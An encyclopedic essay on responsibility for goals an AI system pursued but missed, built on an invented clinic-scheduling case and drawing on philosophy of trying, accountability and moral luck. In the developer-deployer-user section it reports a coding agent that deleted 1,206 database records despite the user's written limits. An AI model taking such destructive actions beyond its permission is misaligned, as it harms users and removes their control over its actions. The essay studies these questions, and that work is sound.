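# Responsibility for goals an AI system pursued but did not fully achieve

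## What it means to miss a goal, and what responsibility is

Responsibility for unachieved goals concerns what an agent, or the people behind it, must answer for when the agent pursues a goal and falls short. Moral philosophers and lawyers developed most of the relevant ideas for human beings. AI systems now also pursue goals over long periods with little supervision, often several at once, and they miss some of them. It is an open question how far the human ideas apply to AI systems and, where they do not, who should answer for a missed goal.

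In an invented case, a clinic serves two equally large districts, where the mean wait for an appointment is 30 days. Its scheduling manager gives an AI system three targets: cut the mean wait to 20 days, keep the difference between the districts to 2 days at most, and use no more than 100 hours of staff overtime a week. The system draws up timetables and offers overtime shifts, and the waits settle at 23 days in one district and 24 in the other. The mean is now 23.5 days and the difference is 1 day, with all 100 hours of overtime used. The system has met two targets but missed the target for the mean wait by 3.5 days. This distance between a goal as stated and the result is called the shortfall.

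Who, if anyone, is responsible for the missing 3.5 days? The system made the timetable, but the manager may have asked for too much, since the three targets conflict. The clinic's directors could have paid for more overtime, and the firm that built the system could have built a better one. Or perhaps nobody is responsible, and patients should be glad of the 6.5 days they gained.

The case raises two questions. The first is whether trying counts for an AI system as it does for a person. Most managers would think better of a human clerk who worked hard on the timetable and got the wait down to 23.5 days than of one who never tried. It is not obvious that a scheduling system can earn the same allowance, or that it needs one. The second question is how organisations should report unmet trade-offs, assess them and assign responsibility for them. An unmet trade-off is a choice that gains on one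 goal by giving up something on another, and leaves at least one stated goal short of its target.

Partial results like the clinic's are common for current systems. A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, engineers wrap it in a program that gives the model an instruction, runs the command the model writes, feeds the output back and repeats the cycle until the model reports that it has finished or time runs out. A task can take a hundred or more steps, and an early mistake can spoil the later work. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 77 tasks at a computer terminal, such as repairing a broken scientific analysis or reproducing a published experiment. Models had three hours for each task and received a score from 0 to 1 for progress. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored 0.95 or higher on 48.1% of the tasks,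 and its mean score was 0.69. On 30 tasks that required an agent to reconstruct a working program's behaviour from examples, the models averaged 0.221 when only a complete pass counted and 0.653 with credit for partial progress.

The higher figure depends on how the designers spaced the rungs of their scoring ladder, so it does not mean that the agents did two thirds of what a customer would have wanted. The clinic has the same difficulty on a small scale. Its system scores zero on the mean wait if the goal is pass or fail, but 65% if the score is the share of the ten-day cut it achieved. How far a run gets also depends on its time limit. Li and colleagues found that 42% of the successful runs succeeded only after the first hour, so a one-hour limit would have turned all of those into partial successes. Runs with the same score can also miss the goal in quite different ways. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*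 (2026), an earlier version of the test, attributed many unfinished runs to agents that ran out of time midway, and others to agents that stopped early because they had checked their own work poorly.

### Kinds of responsibility

The word "responsible" has several senses, and much of the disagreement over a case like the clinic's comes from people using different ones. Tognazzini (2013), in *Responsibility*, separates four of them, drawing on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. In his example, a party guest knocks over an expensive vase. The guest is causally responsible because the guest's movement explains why the vase broke, whether the guest stumbled or swung at it. A court that makes the guest pay holds the guest legally responsible. The host may also judge the guest morally responsible by judging that resentment is in order. On the most popular account, which derives from the philosopher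 P. F. Strawson, to be morally responsible is to be a fitting target of attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Role responsibility, unlike the other three, looks forward and consists of the duties that come with a position, such as a parent's duty to care for a child.

In the clinic, the four senses point in different directions:

- **Causal:** the 3.5 days trace back to the timetable, but equally to the overtime cap, the number of clinicians and the choice of 20 days as a target.
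- **Role:** the waiting list is the scheduling manager's job, and the budget for it is the directors'.
- **Legal:** the answer depends on what the supplier's contract promised and what the law demands of clinics.
- **Moral:** blame needs a wrong, for instance a manager who knew that 20 days was out of reach and promised it to patients anyway.

Someone can be responsible in one sense but not in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. That person caused the explosion but may not deserve blame for it. Blame and legal liability can also fall on different parties. *Responsible AI and Its Stakeholders* (Lima and Cha, 2020) cites the first pedestrian death caused by a self-driving car. By its account, the safety operator was the main person to blame, while Uber, the car's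 owner and co-manufacturer, bore all the liability.

Moral responsibility itself has more than one sense. The philosopher Gary Watson considered a vicious criminal who had suffered an abusive childhood. The man's cruelty expresses what he stands for, so it is his in a way that an animal's aggression is not, yet his history inclines people towards pity. Watson concluded that people are making two different judgements. One concerns attributability, which means that an action expresses the agent's own aims or concerns. The other concerns accountability, which means that others may fairly make demands of the agent and respond with blame when the agent fails to meet them. Shoemaker (2011) argued in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* for a third sense, answerability, in which others can ask the agent to give reasons for what it did.

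For the clinic, attributability concerns whether a wait of 23.5 days expresses any concern of the system's own or only the settings other people gave it. Answerability concerns whether the system can give a reason for ending at 23 and 24 days, and whether that reason had anything to do with the timetable. Accountability concerns who has to face the patients.

Smith (2012), in a reply also titled *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, rejects this division and holds that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. She thinks people are morally responsible for whatever it makes sense to ask them to justify, which includes most of their attitudes but not their height or heartbeat. She treats what others call accountability as answerability in cases where the agent has broken an obligation to someone. Part of her dispute with Shoemaker concerns a mother who cannot stop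 caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Shoemaker says the caring reflects who the mother is but rests on no reasons she could offer, so it is attributable to her but she is not answerable for it. Smith replies that the caring does rest on reasons, which come from the mother's history with her son, and that a mother who gave the child up at birth would probably not feel it. Smith admits that she sees no way to settle the disagreement by argument.

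If Smith is right, the only test of whether the clinic's system is responsible is whether it makes sense to demand a justification from it. Otherwise, a system might be responsible in one sense but not in the others. It seems safer to keep the three senses separate, because showing that a system can explain its timetable does not show that it deserves blame for the timetable.

Scholars of government use "accountability" in a more institutional sense, which is easier to check in an organisation. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens insists on the possibility of consequences because it separates being held to account from merely supplying information. A clinic that posts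 its waiting times online is transparent, but it becomes accountable when, say, a health authority can call in its directors, ask why they capped overtime at 100 hours, and cut their funding if the answer is poor.

Novelli, Taddeo and Floridi (2023), in *Accountability in artificial intelligence*, apply this relation to AI and separate it from moral responsibility. A person can morally judge their own conduct in private, but accountability requires someone else to ask them to explain it. They note that a party can be accountable without being morally responsible, as under strict liability, where the law makes someone pay without proof of fault. So the clinic might well have to account for the 3.5 days even if nobody did anything wrong.

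### Developer, deployer and user

The developer builds the system, the deployer puts it to work in an organisation, and the user gives it tasks. In the clinic, these are a software firm, the clinic itself and the scheduling manager. In reality, these roles are often split or combined. The developer may be two companies, one that trained the language model and another that built a scheduling product on it, and in a small practice one doctor may be both deployer and user.

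Each party controls something the others do not. The developer shapes how the system weighs one target against another, but may never see this clinic's waiting list. The deployer decides how much overtime is available and what the system may change without asking. The user chooses the numbers and the wording, and is usually the first to see the result. No single party knows everything relevant. This is one source of what philosophers call a responsibility gap, in which someone seems to deserve blame for a failure but no one meets the conditions for blame.

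Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, identifies another difficulty in how people give permission. Users authorise a task in ordinary language, the agent then acts through many small operations, and the harm appears only in their combined outcome. The essay's main example is a coding agent from the company Replit, which deleted 1,206 records from an entrepreneur's database on the ninth day, although he had written his limits in capital letters. Huang, who relies on press accounts of such incidents, observes that an approval log can show that a user consented to every operation without showing where the operations were leading.

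The clinic's manager could be in that position, having approved each week's timetable without ever approving 23.5 days. The essay ends by asking who is responsible when nobody specified an outcome. The manager did specify one, in three exact numbers, but didn't say which number to relax if they could not all be met.

### Three things called the system's goal

Whether an AI system missed its goal depends on which goal is meant. "Goal" can refer to at least three things: what training rewarded, what the instructions ask for, or the end that the system's behaviour in fact serves. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) draws the same distinction between a training criterion, a deployment instruction and the objective that describes deployed behaviour.

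The goals an AI system pursues can differ from what anyone intended because of how developers make these systems. A newly trained language model has learned to predict text and has no particular task. Developers then reward outputs they like and penalise those they do not, and the model generalises from these examples to new situations. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes an AI's goals as a complex set of generalisations from its training data, two rounds of examples and rewards, the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and the environment.

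*An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) reviews two ways in which the match can fail. In reward misspecification, the developer rewards the wrong thing. One form is misweighting, where the reward tracks the right properties but gives them the wrong relative importance. If the scheduling firm's training rewarded equality between districts more heavily than short waits, that would explain why the clinic got a difference of 1 day when the manager would have accepted 2. In goal misgeneralisation, the reward can be sound, but the system learns to pursue something else that accompanied the intended goal in training. The system remains competent, unlike in an ordinary malfunction. For example, if every good timetable in training happened to use all the available overtime, a system might learn to use up overtime, and it would look faultless until a good timetable needed less.

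The clinic's figures are not enough to show which of these explanations is right. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that trainers reward a system for what it does but largely don't know why it does it, because many different goals can produce the same behaviour. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and denies that goal-directedness is an objective measure. On that view, ascribing a goal to a system means reporting how well a formal model fits it, and it is hard to tell a goal from a more specific version of the same goal. "Shorten the waits" and "shorten the waits but keep the districts a day apart" fit the clinic's result equally well. More runs would help somewhat. If the manager allowed a larger difference between the districts and their waits still came out a day apart, the second description would gain support, though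 others would still fit.

The 3.5 days are a shortfall from the instruction, because the instruction set the target of 20 days. The same timetable might count as a good result when measured against what training rewarded. And if the system's behaviour put equality between the districts ahead of short waits, it is doubtful that the system ever tried to reach 20 days and failed.

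## What trying is, and the ways an attempt can fall short

Someone who sleeps through an exam does not pass it, but did not try to pass it either. Saying that a person tried is therefore a claim about the person as well as the result. Philosophers call an instance of trying an attempt, whether or not it succeeds. They ask what must be true of someone who tries to do something, such as open a door, as opposed to someone who tries figs or a new diet. The answer affects how good an excuse "I tried" can be, because if trying takes very little, almost anyone who missed a goal can claim to have tried.

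### What happens when someone tries

Brian O'Shaughnessy held in 1973 that trying is an act of will. When a woman opens a door, her willing is one part of the larger action that ends with the door open. In 1992, Adams and Mele treated trying as a process that sometimes extends to the movements of the body, and perhaps beyond it, and sometimes stops short. On their view, if the woman succeeds, her trying is her opening of the door.

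In *Let me go and try*, Ludwig calls such views inflationary because they treat trying as a thing whose nature philosophers can investigate. His own view is deflationary. He thinks "she tried to open the door" is short for "she did something with the intention of opening the door". On this view, "tried" links what she did to a further aim and does not name a special event.

Gideon Yaffe built his account for the criminal law. A crime has components that must all be in place before it is complete. Theft, for example, requires that someone take a thing, that the thing belong to another person, and that the owner not agree. On Yaffe's Guiding Commitment View, which Duff, in *Guiding Commitments and Criminal Liability for Attempts*, sets out and criticises, a person attempts a crime if and only if two conditions hold for every component:

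- **Commitment:** the person intends the component, or it would come about if the intention played its proper causal role.
- **Guidance:** the person's commitment to the component guides what they do.

In *A conditional theory of trying*, David-Hillel Ruben argues that a sentence about trying describes only what would have happened in better conditions. "She tried to open the door" means roughly that she would have opened it intentionally if she had been skilled enough and nothing had stood in her way. On his view, attempts do not exist in addition to the things people do.

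Jonathan Payton replies that attempts are real events. If Charlie and David both saw Alice try to kiss Beth, they must both have seen some "it". Seeing Alice is not enough, because Charlie could have seen her by looking at her feet from under the table. Ruben (2022), in *Reply to 'attempts'*, answers that the two men saw an action, such as Alice leaning forward, which she believed was a means to the kiss. Payton asks why that action is not the attempt. Ruben's reason is that people sometimes try without acting.

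Ruben also gives a counting argument in *The Physical Action Theory of Trying*. A man may try to stop a flood by starting a pump, lowering a barrier and closing a sluice, all of which are needed. He makes one attempt but performs three actions, so the attempt cannot be identical to any one of them. Ruben argues that it isn't all three taken together either, because the same attempt could have included one action fewer.

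This dispute matters less for responsibility than one might expect because, as Ludwig points out, almost any account of trying would support a conditional like Ruben's. We can therefore use the conditional to test whether someone tried, even if it isn't a definition of trying. Suppose a clerk blames a broken computer for an unfinished timetable. If a working computer would have made no difference, the clerk probably wasn't trying to finish it.

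### Four hard cases

Ludwig imagines someone who unknowingly receives an injection that blocks the nerve signals to the muscles. The person decides to raise an arm, but the arm doesn't even twitch. It seems natural to say that this person tried. Ruben finds support in two patients whom William James described in the nineteenth century, both of whom had lost all feeling in a limb. Someone blindfolded them, held the limb down and asked them to move it. When the blindfold came off, they were surprised that it had not moved. Ruben argues that an intention alone would not explain the surprise, since people often intend to do something and then don't do it. A sceptic could answer that the patients only believed they had tried. Ruben replies, without defending the claim, that nobody can be wrong about having tried, and he challenges the sceptic to explain how a rational person could make that mistake.

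All four accounts allow that the paralysed person tried. For O'Shaughnessy the willing took place, and for Adams and Mele the process stopped early. Yaffe accepts that trying need not be an action, and Ruben's conditional is true because the arm would have risen if the nerves had worked. The case is harder to explain under the common-sense idea that people always try to do one thing by doing another. Ludwig keeps something close to that idea only by stretching "doing" to cover the moment when an intention starts to operate, which he admits is not an action. He still prefers this to acts of will, because he finds no intention to perform them in himself and thinks that if people can will something without a prior act of will, they may equally be able to raise an arm without one.

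Philosophers disagree more sharply about whether preparation counts as trying. Duff describes a man who plans to rob a shop but thinks he is unfit. The man believes that eating a newly advertised breakfast cereal for a week will make him strong enough, so he tugs at a jammed wardrobe door to get the shoes he needs to go out and buy it. On Yaffe's view, he is already trying to rob the shop, because he intends every component of a robbery and that intention guides what he is doing. Yaffe accepts this but thinks that no court should convict the man, because such behaviour has too many innocent explanations to be good evidence.

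Duff replies that the man is not trying to rob a shop. He also thinks the man deserves less censure than if he had got further, because his crime has not yet taken any shape in the world he shares with other people. Paul (2014), in *Embarking on a Crime*, adds that the man might confess, which would supply the missing evidence.

The other theories of trying do no better with the man at the wardrobe. Ruben's conditional seems true of him, since he would go on to rob the shop if nothing stopped him. If trying is an act of will or a process, someone still has to say when he begins to will the robbery.

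Duff has two further objections to Yaffe. Yaffe justifies punishing failed attempts because the person who fails has responded to the reasons against the crime as badly as the person who succeeds. (Whether the two deserve equal blame is a separate dispute.) Duff points out that, in the same way, someone who recklessly endangers others and by luck injures nobody has ignored the same reasons as someone who takes that risk and injures somebody. So Yaffe's argument gives no reason to punish attempts in general while leaving harmless recklessness unpunished.

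Duff's remaining objection concerns circumstances that a person suspects but does not aim at. Two buyers might each suspect that the goods they are about to buy are stolen. One has qualms but goes ahead anyway, while the other doesn't care, and the police stop both before the sale. On Yaffe's view, the suspicion counts towards an attempt only if it matters to the buyer's thinking, so only the buyer with qualms has attempted to receive stolen goods. Duff calls this result bizarre. He would instead ask whether the buyer would have committed the crime by finishing what he set out to do, given the facts and his state of mind at the time.

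Paul's solution is to stop asking when trying begins. She observes that trying has no halfway stage, because anyone who is trying to do something has already tried to do it. Doing does have a halfway stage, since a man who is crossing a street may be hit by a car before he has crossed it. Paul proposes that a criminal attempt begins when the person can correctly be described as doing the crime. A man who walks to a shop to buy rat poison for his great-aunt's omelette is not yet poisoning her, but he is once he puts the poison in it.

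On this account, a step is mere preparation if the person takes it partly because they believe they still lack the circumstances, means or ability to act at will. The would-be robber is only preparing when he eats cereal because he thinks he is too weak for the robbery. Paul thinks the law should leave such people room to change their minds before they become guilty of anything. She is proposing a legal standard, and she does not claim that it matches who deserves blame.

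Outside the law, whether preparation counts as an attempt seems to depend on the question being asked. Holguín and Lederman (2022), in *Trying without fail*, imagine that you promise a friend to try to climb Everest. You train hard and buy tickets to Nepal, and then a pandemic cancels the trip. If a stranger asks whether you have ever tried to climb Everest, "yes" would be misleading, but if your friend asks whether you even tried, "of course" seems true. The friend's question is closer to the one people ask when they assign blame, because it concerns whether you took the promise seriously.

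Suppose a man aims at his enemy and pulls the trigger of a gun he wrongly believes is loaded. He tried to kill on all four accounts, because he willed it, the process got as far as his finger, his commitment to killing his enemy guided him, and he would have succeeded if the gun had been loaded. The judge Oliver Wendell Holmes held that a criminal attempt must bring the person dangerously close to success. Paul objects that this test would exclude the man with the empty gun, along with people who shoot to kill but miss by a wide margin.

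But Paul's own account may exclude the gunman too, because it requires that success be possible in the circumstances. So a person who sticks pins into a voodoo doll is not murdering anyone, and neither were Carole Hargis and her lover when they put a non-venomous tarantula into her husband's pie. Someone who shoots a corpse, believing the person is alive, is not guilty of attempted murder either. Paul says that courts should describe the circumstances broadly and in a way that is generous to the plan. But it is hard to see which description would make killing possible for the gunman, who has no bullet, and still rule it out for the person who shoots a corpse.

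All of these people thought they could succeed. Holguín and Lederman argue that people can also try to do what they know to be impossible. For example, you might push a brick wall as hard as you can to prove that nobody can push it over. Their opponents say that you would only be acting as if you were trying. But if the wall did fall, it would be odd to explain that you had been pretending. And if a company had someone push its wall in front of shareholders to show how strong the wall was, a pretend push would make the demonstration a fraud.

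Ludwig agrees that such attempts are real, and thinks that the person pushing also intends to topple the wall. Holguín and Lederman deny this, since the person might badly want the wall to stay up. If they are right, Yaffe's account is too narrow for ordinary trying, because it requires an intention to succeed. Ruben's account has a difficulty here as well, and impossible actions come first among the five objections he takes up in *A conditional theory of trying*. Nobody can divide an angle of 60 degrees into three equal parts with only a straightedge and compass. A teacher may still try it in front of a class, but it seems false that she would have succeeded with more skill and fewer obstacles. (It is harder to say whether someone can try for two goals while knowing that only one is possible, as in a video game that the philosopher Michael Bratman devised.)

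If people can try without moving, without any chance of success and without even wanting to succeed, then "I tried" is a weak excuse by itself. Anyone deciding whether to excuse a failure will also want to know how hard and how well the person tried.

### Trying hard enough

People sometimes use "try" in a more demanding way, as when they boast of winning at tennis without even trying. Holguín and Lederman suggest that "try" then means something like "try hard". A sensible standard for trying hard enough is the effort others could reasonably expect, given the stakes, the person's abilities and what else needed doing. Ten minutes of searching may be plenty for a lost umbrella, for example, but far too little for a lost child. This standard is more sensible than requiring enough effort to succeed, which would mean that almost every failure at a possible task showed too little effort, making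 "I tried" useless as an excuse.

Even with a standard in place, effort is hard to measure. Ludwig discusses an offer of a million euros for trying to run a mile in under five minutes, payable whether or not the runner succeeds. The sponsor would have to tell a real attempt from a pretended one. The finishing time is not enough, because a talented runner can jog a mile faster than others can sprint it. The runner's feeling of strain is also unreliable. Ruben cites studies in which some paralysed patients felt no effort when they tried to move a limb, while others felt a great deal.

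Mental effort is harder still. *The "Effort Elephant" in the Room*, a review in *Perspectives on Psychological Science*, concludes that after decades of research, psychologists still do not know what cognitive effort is. Their definitions are often imprecise and sometimes contradict one another. The philosopher Gwen Bradford has proposed a unit of effort that would in principle let people compare an hour of piano practice with an hour of mathematics, but it will be of little use until someone finds a way to measure effort in those units.

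*Can we measure effort in cognitive tasks?*, a preprint, explores whether methods from psychological testing could help. One of them is the Rasch model, which gives the probability P of a correct answer from a person's ability θ and the difficulty b of the question:

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

When ability equals difficulty, the person has an even chance. Because the model puts people and tasks on one scale, it might show how demanding a task is for a particular person. It can't show how hard the person tried, because it uses only right and wrong answers. If a gifted person who coasts and a weaker person who strains give the same answers, the model assigns them the same ability. Researchers in educational testing also look at response times, since a student who answers faster than anyone could read the question has probably guessed. Response times can reveal a lack of effort, but a slow answer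 does not prove that the student was thinking.

Comparing people with their own usual performance may help more. If the runner usually takes 5 minutes 20 seconds and then runs 4 minutes 58 seconds with a million euros at stake, she was probably holding back before, although she might have improved or had a good day. At work, the best evidence of how hard someone tried is often what they left undone. A clerk who stopped at noon and never looked for empty appointments did not try very hard to shorten the waits, even if the morning was tiring.

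### Six ways to miss a goal

Imagine that six people say they will run a mile in under five minutes, and none of them does. Each misses the goal in a different way:

- **No attempt.** One buys running shoes, reads about training and never runs the mile.
- **Too little effort.** One eases off on the last lap with breath to spare.
- **An unskilled attempt.** One runs as hard as she can, but sprints the first lap and has nothing left for the rest.
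- **A good attempt defeated by chance.** One paces the race well and is on course to finish in time when another runner falls and brings him down.
- **An attempt at the impossible.** One is eighty years old and could not run a mile in five minutes however hard or well he ran.
- **A goal given up for another.** One is on course to finish in time, but stops to help a runner who has collapsed.

Finishing times alone would not distinguish these people. The runner who eased off and the one who sprinted too early might finish together. The eighty-year-old and the runner who stopped to help might both finish several minutes late, but only the helper could have met the goal, and she chose to help instead. She still attempted the mile, because she was aiming for the target time until she stopped. If she had decided before the start to spend the race looking after other runners, she would not have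 attempted it.

A single miss can also have several causes. The clinic's 3.5 days, for example, may have fallen short partly because the targets conflicted and partly because the timetable was clumsy. To separate the two, the manager would need to know the shortest mean wait that a competent scheduler could have reached while meeting the other two targets.

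## Whether the outcome changes how much blame is due

Two assassins, Ada and Bruno, each wait at a window for a different victim. They have the same rifle, skill and intention to kill, and they take equal care over the shot. Ada's bullet kills her victim. Bruno's victim trips as he fires, and the bullet passes overhead. Bruno tried to kill under every theory of trying, and he tried as hard as Ada did. Many people would still think worse of Ada, and American courts would usually punish her more. Does she deserve more blame than Bruno, or do they differ only in luck?

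The same question arises for ordinary goals. Suppose the clinic had kept the same timetable through a winter in which fewer people fell ill, and the mean wait had dropped to 20 days. The manager would have met the target with the same decisions. Anyone who criticises the manager for a wait of 23.5 days has to say whether the blame depends on the length of the wait or only on the decisions behind it.

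### The argument for equal blame

The case for blaming Ada and Bruno equally is short:

1. We can morally assess people only to the extent that what we assess depends on factors under their control.
2. Ada and Bruno differ only in whether the victim tripped, and neither of them controlled that.
3. So Ada and Bruno are equally blameworthy.

Philosophers call the claim about control the control principle, and it fits many everyday excuses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) gives the example of a woman who steps on your toes because someone pushed her. Once you learn this, you will probably stop blaming her. In another example, two drivers take every precaution, but a dog runs out in front of one of them and dies. It seems wrong to blame that driver more than the other.

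Resultant luck is luck in how an action turns out. Nobody denies that it exists, but philosophers disagree about whether it can change how much praise or blame a person deserves. If it can, there is resultant moral luck. Bernard Williams, who introduced the phrase "moral luck", expected it to sound like a contradiction.

Everyday judgements seem to conflict with the control principle, since people tend to blame murderers more than failed murderers. But we could explain this without supposing that Ada deserves more blame. We rarely know how firmly someone meant to kill, and success is some evidence of a serious plan. Ada and Bruno are equally committed by stipulation, but we may still react to them as if they were strangers in a news report. The law may also punish completed crimes more for other reasons, such as deterrence, and people may wrongly infer that the punishments match what criminals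 deserve. But the law doesn't always punish completed crimes more. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, punishes attempts and completed crimes equally for at least some offences.

### Objections about control

Thomas Nagel found the control principle compelling but showed in the 1970s that it is hard to limit. Khoury's *Moral Luck* goes through the argument. Suppose we ignore what happened to the two bullets and blame Ada and Bruno for their intentions. Intentions depend on circumstances, which people often don't choose. Two judges might be equally corruptible, but only one is ever offered a bribe. We could blame both judges for their characters instead, but character depends on genes and upbringing. And whatever people do has earlier causes that they did not control. Nagel wrote that the area of genuine agency seems to shrink "to an extensionless point".

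Nagel thought the control principle still seemed right in each new case, and he did not conclude that it is false. He also thought the problem may have no solution. Given his argument, anyone who appeals to control to argue that Bruno is as blameworthy as Ada has to explain why the same appeal does not excuse them both.

Most philosophers who write about moral luck accept that luck in circumstances and character can affect how much blame a person deserves, but deny that luck in results can. Hartman argues in *Moral Luck and the Unfairness of Morality* that fairness cannot justify that position. He imagines one person who drives home drunk from a party and kills a pedestrian, and another who drives in the same way but hits an empty kerb. A third would have driven drunk too, but her employer called her in to work and she never went to the party. On the popular view, the two drivers are equally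 blameworthy, and both are more blameworthy than the woman at work.

Hartman asks what makes it fair to blame the driver who hit the kerb more than the woman at work. He suggests two conditions: the drunk driving depended at least partly on the driver's free choice, and the driver had a fair opportunity to avoid it. The pedestrian's death also meets both conditions, because it depended on a choice to drive drunk, and the driver who caused it could have foreseen it and taken a taxi. Hartman adds that people often can't choose which temptations they face, whereas anyone can avoid the risk of killing someone by drunk driving. If either kind of luck is unfair, luck in circumstances seems more unfair.

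This seems a good reply to the complaint that extra blame for the death would be unfair. It gives less support to the claim that the extra blame is deserved, because Hartman's two conditions are necessary for blame but not sufficient. A driver could meet both for the death and still be no more blameworthy than the driver who hit the kerb.

Hartman also offers a more direct argument, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Three people plan a murder. One sneezes and never pulls the trigger, another fires but hits a passing bird, and the third kills the victim. If the person who sneezed is less blameworthy than the one who hit the bird, then by analogy the one who hit the bird is less blameworthy than the killer. Critics deny that the person who sneezed is less blameworthy, since a sneeze seems too slight to lessen anyone's blame. A difference in blame is more plausible between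 a man who became a Nazi collaborator and a man who would have become one if his firm had not moved him to Argentina. But those two men lived quite different lives, so their case is weaker evidence about two assassins who did the same thing.

One can also give up the control principle and still blame Ada and Bruno equally. Khoury imagines a student, Ari, who has strongly condemned a drunk driver for a fatal crash but thought little of the times he drove home tipsy himself. After comparing the cases, Ari decides that equally negligent drivers deserve the same blame whether or not anyone dies, because they have the same negligent character. He accepts that people do not fully control their characters. Nagel's argument has less force against Ari because Ari never claimed that responsibility requires full control, but he does have to explain why luck in character may affect blame when luck in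 results may not.

Other philosophers object to the claim that Ada did not control the difference between herself and Bruno. The legal philosopher Michael Moore describes a killer who checks every bullet, tests the gun, keeps help away and fires at close range. He thinks it is natural to say that the killer controls the victim's death, even without controlling everything that might have prevented it. Tiffany (2023), in *Inclusive Blameworthiness and the Wrongfulness of Causing Harm*, gives the example of a builder who throws heavy debris onto a busy pavement. If a brick hits someone, "I had no control over whether anyone was injured" is a terrible excuse, because the builder could have stopped throwing things.

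Moore and Tiffany are right that Ada controlled the death in this ordinary sense, since she could have put the rifle down. But as Tiffany recognises, controlling whether you kill someone is different from controlling whether you kill rather than miss. Neither Ada nor Bruno had the second kind of control. The argument for equal blame depends only on their lacking it, so the objection doesn't refute the argument.

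### Regret without blame

Williams described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver will feel what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander would not feel, however sorry they were. Agent-regret involves the thought that it would have been much better to have acted otherwise, and may come with a wish to make amends to those hurt. Friends will try to comfort the driver by telling him it was not his fault, but there would be something odd about a driver who readily agreed and thought no more about it.

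Those who think Ada and Bruno are equally to blame can appeal to agent-regret to argue that results can change what a person should feel and do without changing how much blame the person deserves. Susan Wolf goes further and describes an unnamed virtue of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions beyond what one is strictly responsible for. Moore replies that if it is appropriate for people to blame themselves more when they do more harm, no good reason remains to deny moral luck. But the lorry driver has nothing to blame himself for, so agent-regret cannot simply be a form of self-blame.

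Williams was questioning how important blame is. He later accepted that something like the control principle is built into morality, but he thought that morality in this sense is only part of the question of how to live. He described an artist who leaves his family to paint, and suggested that the paintings might turn out to justify his decision. On this reading, Williams could allow that Ada and Bruno are morally on a par, but he would deny that this answers every question worth asking about what they did.

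### Scope and degree

Michael Zimmerman accepts that Ada is responsible for a death and Bruno is not, but he holds that they are equally to blame. He separates the scope of responsibility, which is what an agent is responsible for, from its degree, which is how praiseworthy or blameworthy the agent is. In his words, quoted by Khoury, "degree of responsibility counts for everything, scope for nothing". Luck widened the scope of Ada's responsibility to include a death without making her more blameworthy.

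Zimmerman applies the same reasoning to every kind of luck. On his view, someone who never thought of murder, but would freely have committed one in other circumstances, is as blameworthy as a person who did, even though the scope of their responsibility is empty. Khoury points out that this makes nearly everyone both maximally blameworthy and maximally praiseworthy, because almost any of us would have done almost anything under some circumstances. Nathan Hanna objects with the case of Jenny, who grew up in a peaceful utopia and never developed the traits she would need to resist a tyranny. She would collaborate with one if it arose, but it is hard to believe that she is as guilty as a real collaborator. These objections matter less for Ada and Bruno, who both formed the intention to kill and acted on it. A person can accept Zimmerman's treatment of the two assassins and reject what his view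 implies about Jenny, as long as they can give a reason for treating the cases differently.

Khoury thinks Zimmerman concedes too much. He sees little point in calling someone responsible for a death if that makes no difference to how blameworthy they are. In his view, people are fundamentally responsible for their willings, the mental part of what they do. Ada and Bruno willed the same thing, so luck changes neither the degree nor the scope of their responsibility, and strictly speaking Ada is not responsible for the death.

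This position is tidy, but it makes many ordinary judgements false. It also discards a judgement that has uses apart from measuring blame. If someone has to pay for the funeral, it should be Ada, not Bruno. The victim's family will want to know whether he died by accident or because someone killed him, and they could not learn that from a list of what people willed.

One way to keep those uses is to separate two concepts of responsibility, internal and external, each with its own scope and degree. Internal responsibility covers only willings. Luck in results changes neither its scope nor its degree, so Ada and Bruno have the same internal responsibility and deserve the same resentment. External responsibility covers actions and their outcomes, and luck can change both its scope and its degree. Suppose two arsonists set fire to a warehouse, and one of the fires nearly goes out by itself. Both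 arsonists may be externally responsible for the loss, but the one whose fire did most of the damage is more responsible. Zimmerman's distinction can't account for this difference, because his only measure of degree is how blameworthy the person is. External responsibility still depends on internal responsibility. A man pushed into a shop window breaks the glass, but he isn't externally responsible for it because he willed nothing.

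In *Two Dimensions of Responsibility in Crime, Tort, and Moral Luck*, Zipursky uses a similar distinction to explain a pattern in the law. Fault-expressing responsibility concerns how far someone's conduct can express a faulty character, while agency-linking responsibility concerns whether an event counts as something the person did. A negligent driver who injures a pedestrian must pay compensation, but an equally negligent driver who injures nobody pays nothing. The drivers may show the same fault, but only the first is responsible for an injury in the agency-linking sense.

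These distinctions work well for compensation, but they may not persuade someone who thinks Ada deserves more blame. That person can reply that they meant blame for a killing, and that calling it external does not make it less important. Two cases from Matt Talbert bear on this. In one, two assassins shoot the same victim, and either shot would have killed him. In the other, the victim is hardier and it takes both shots to kill him. Theories of causation disagree about which pair contributed more to the death. Talbert finds it implausible that we must choose a theory of causation before we can say how blameworthy the assassins are. If he is right, causal contribution affects what people are responsible for but not how much blame they deserve.

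### Whether harm makes an act more wrong

Tiffany thinks that the defenders of equal blame have overlooked part of what blame depends on. On this account, the blame a person deserves for an act is proportional to the product of two things:

deserved blame ∝ W × R

W is how wrong the act was. R is how responsible the person was for it, from 0 for someone with a full excuse to 1 for someone with none. A child who commits a robbery has a lower R than an adult who commits the same one. A shoplifter has a lower W than a murderer, even if both are fully responsible. Tiffany warns against using the formula to calculate blame precisely.

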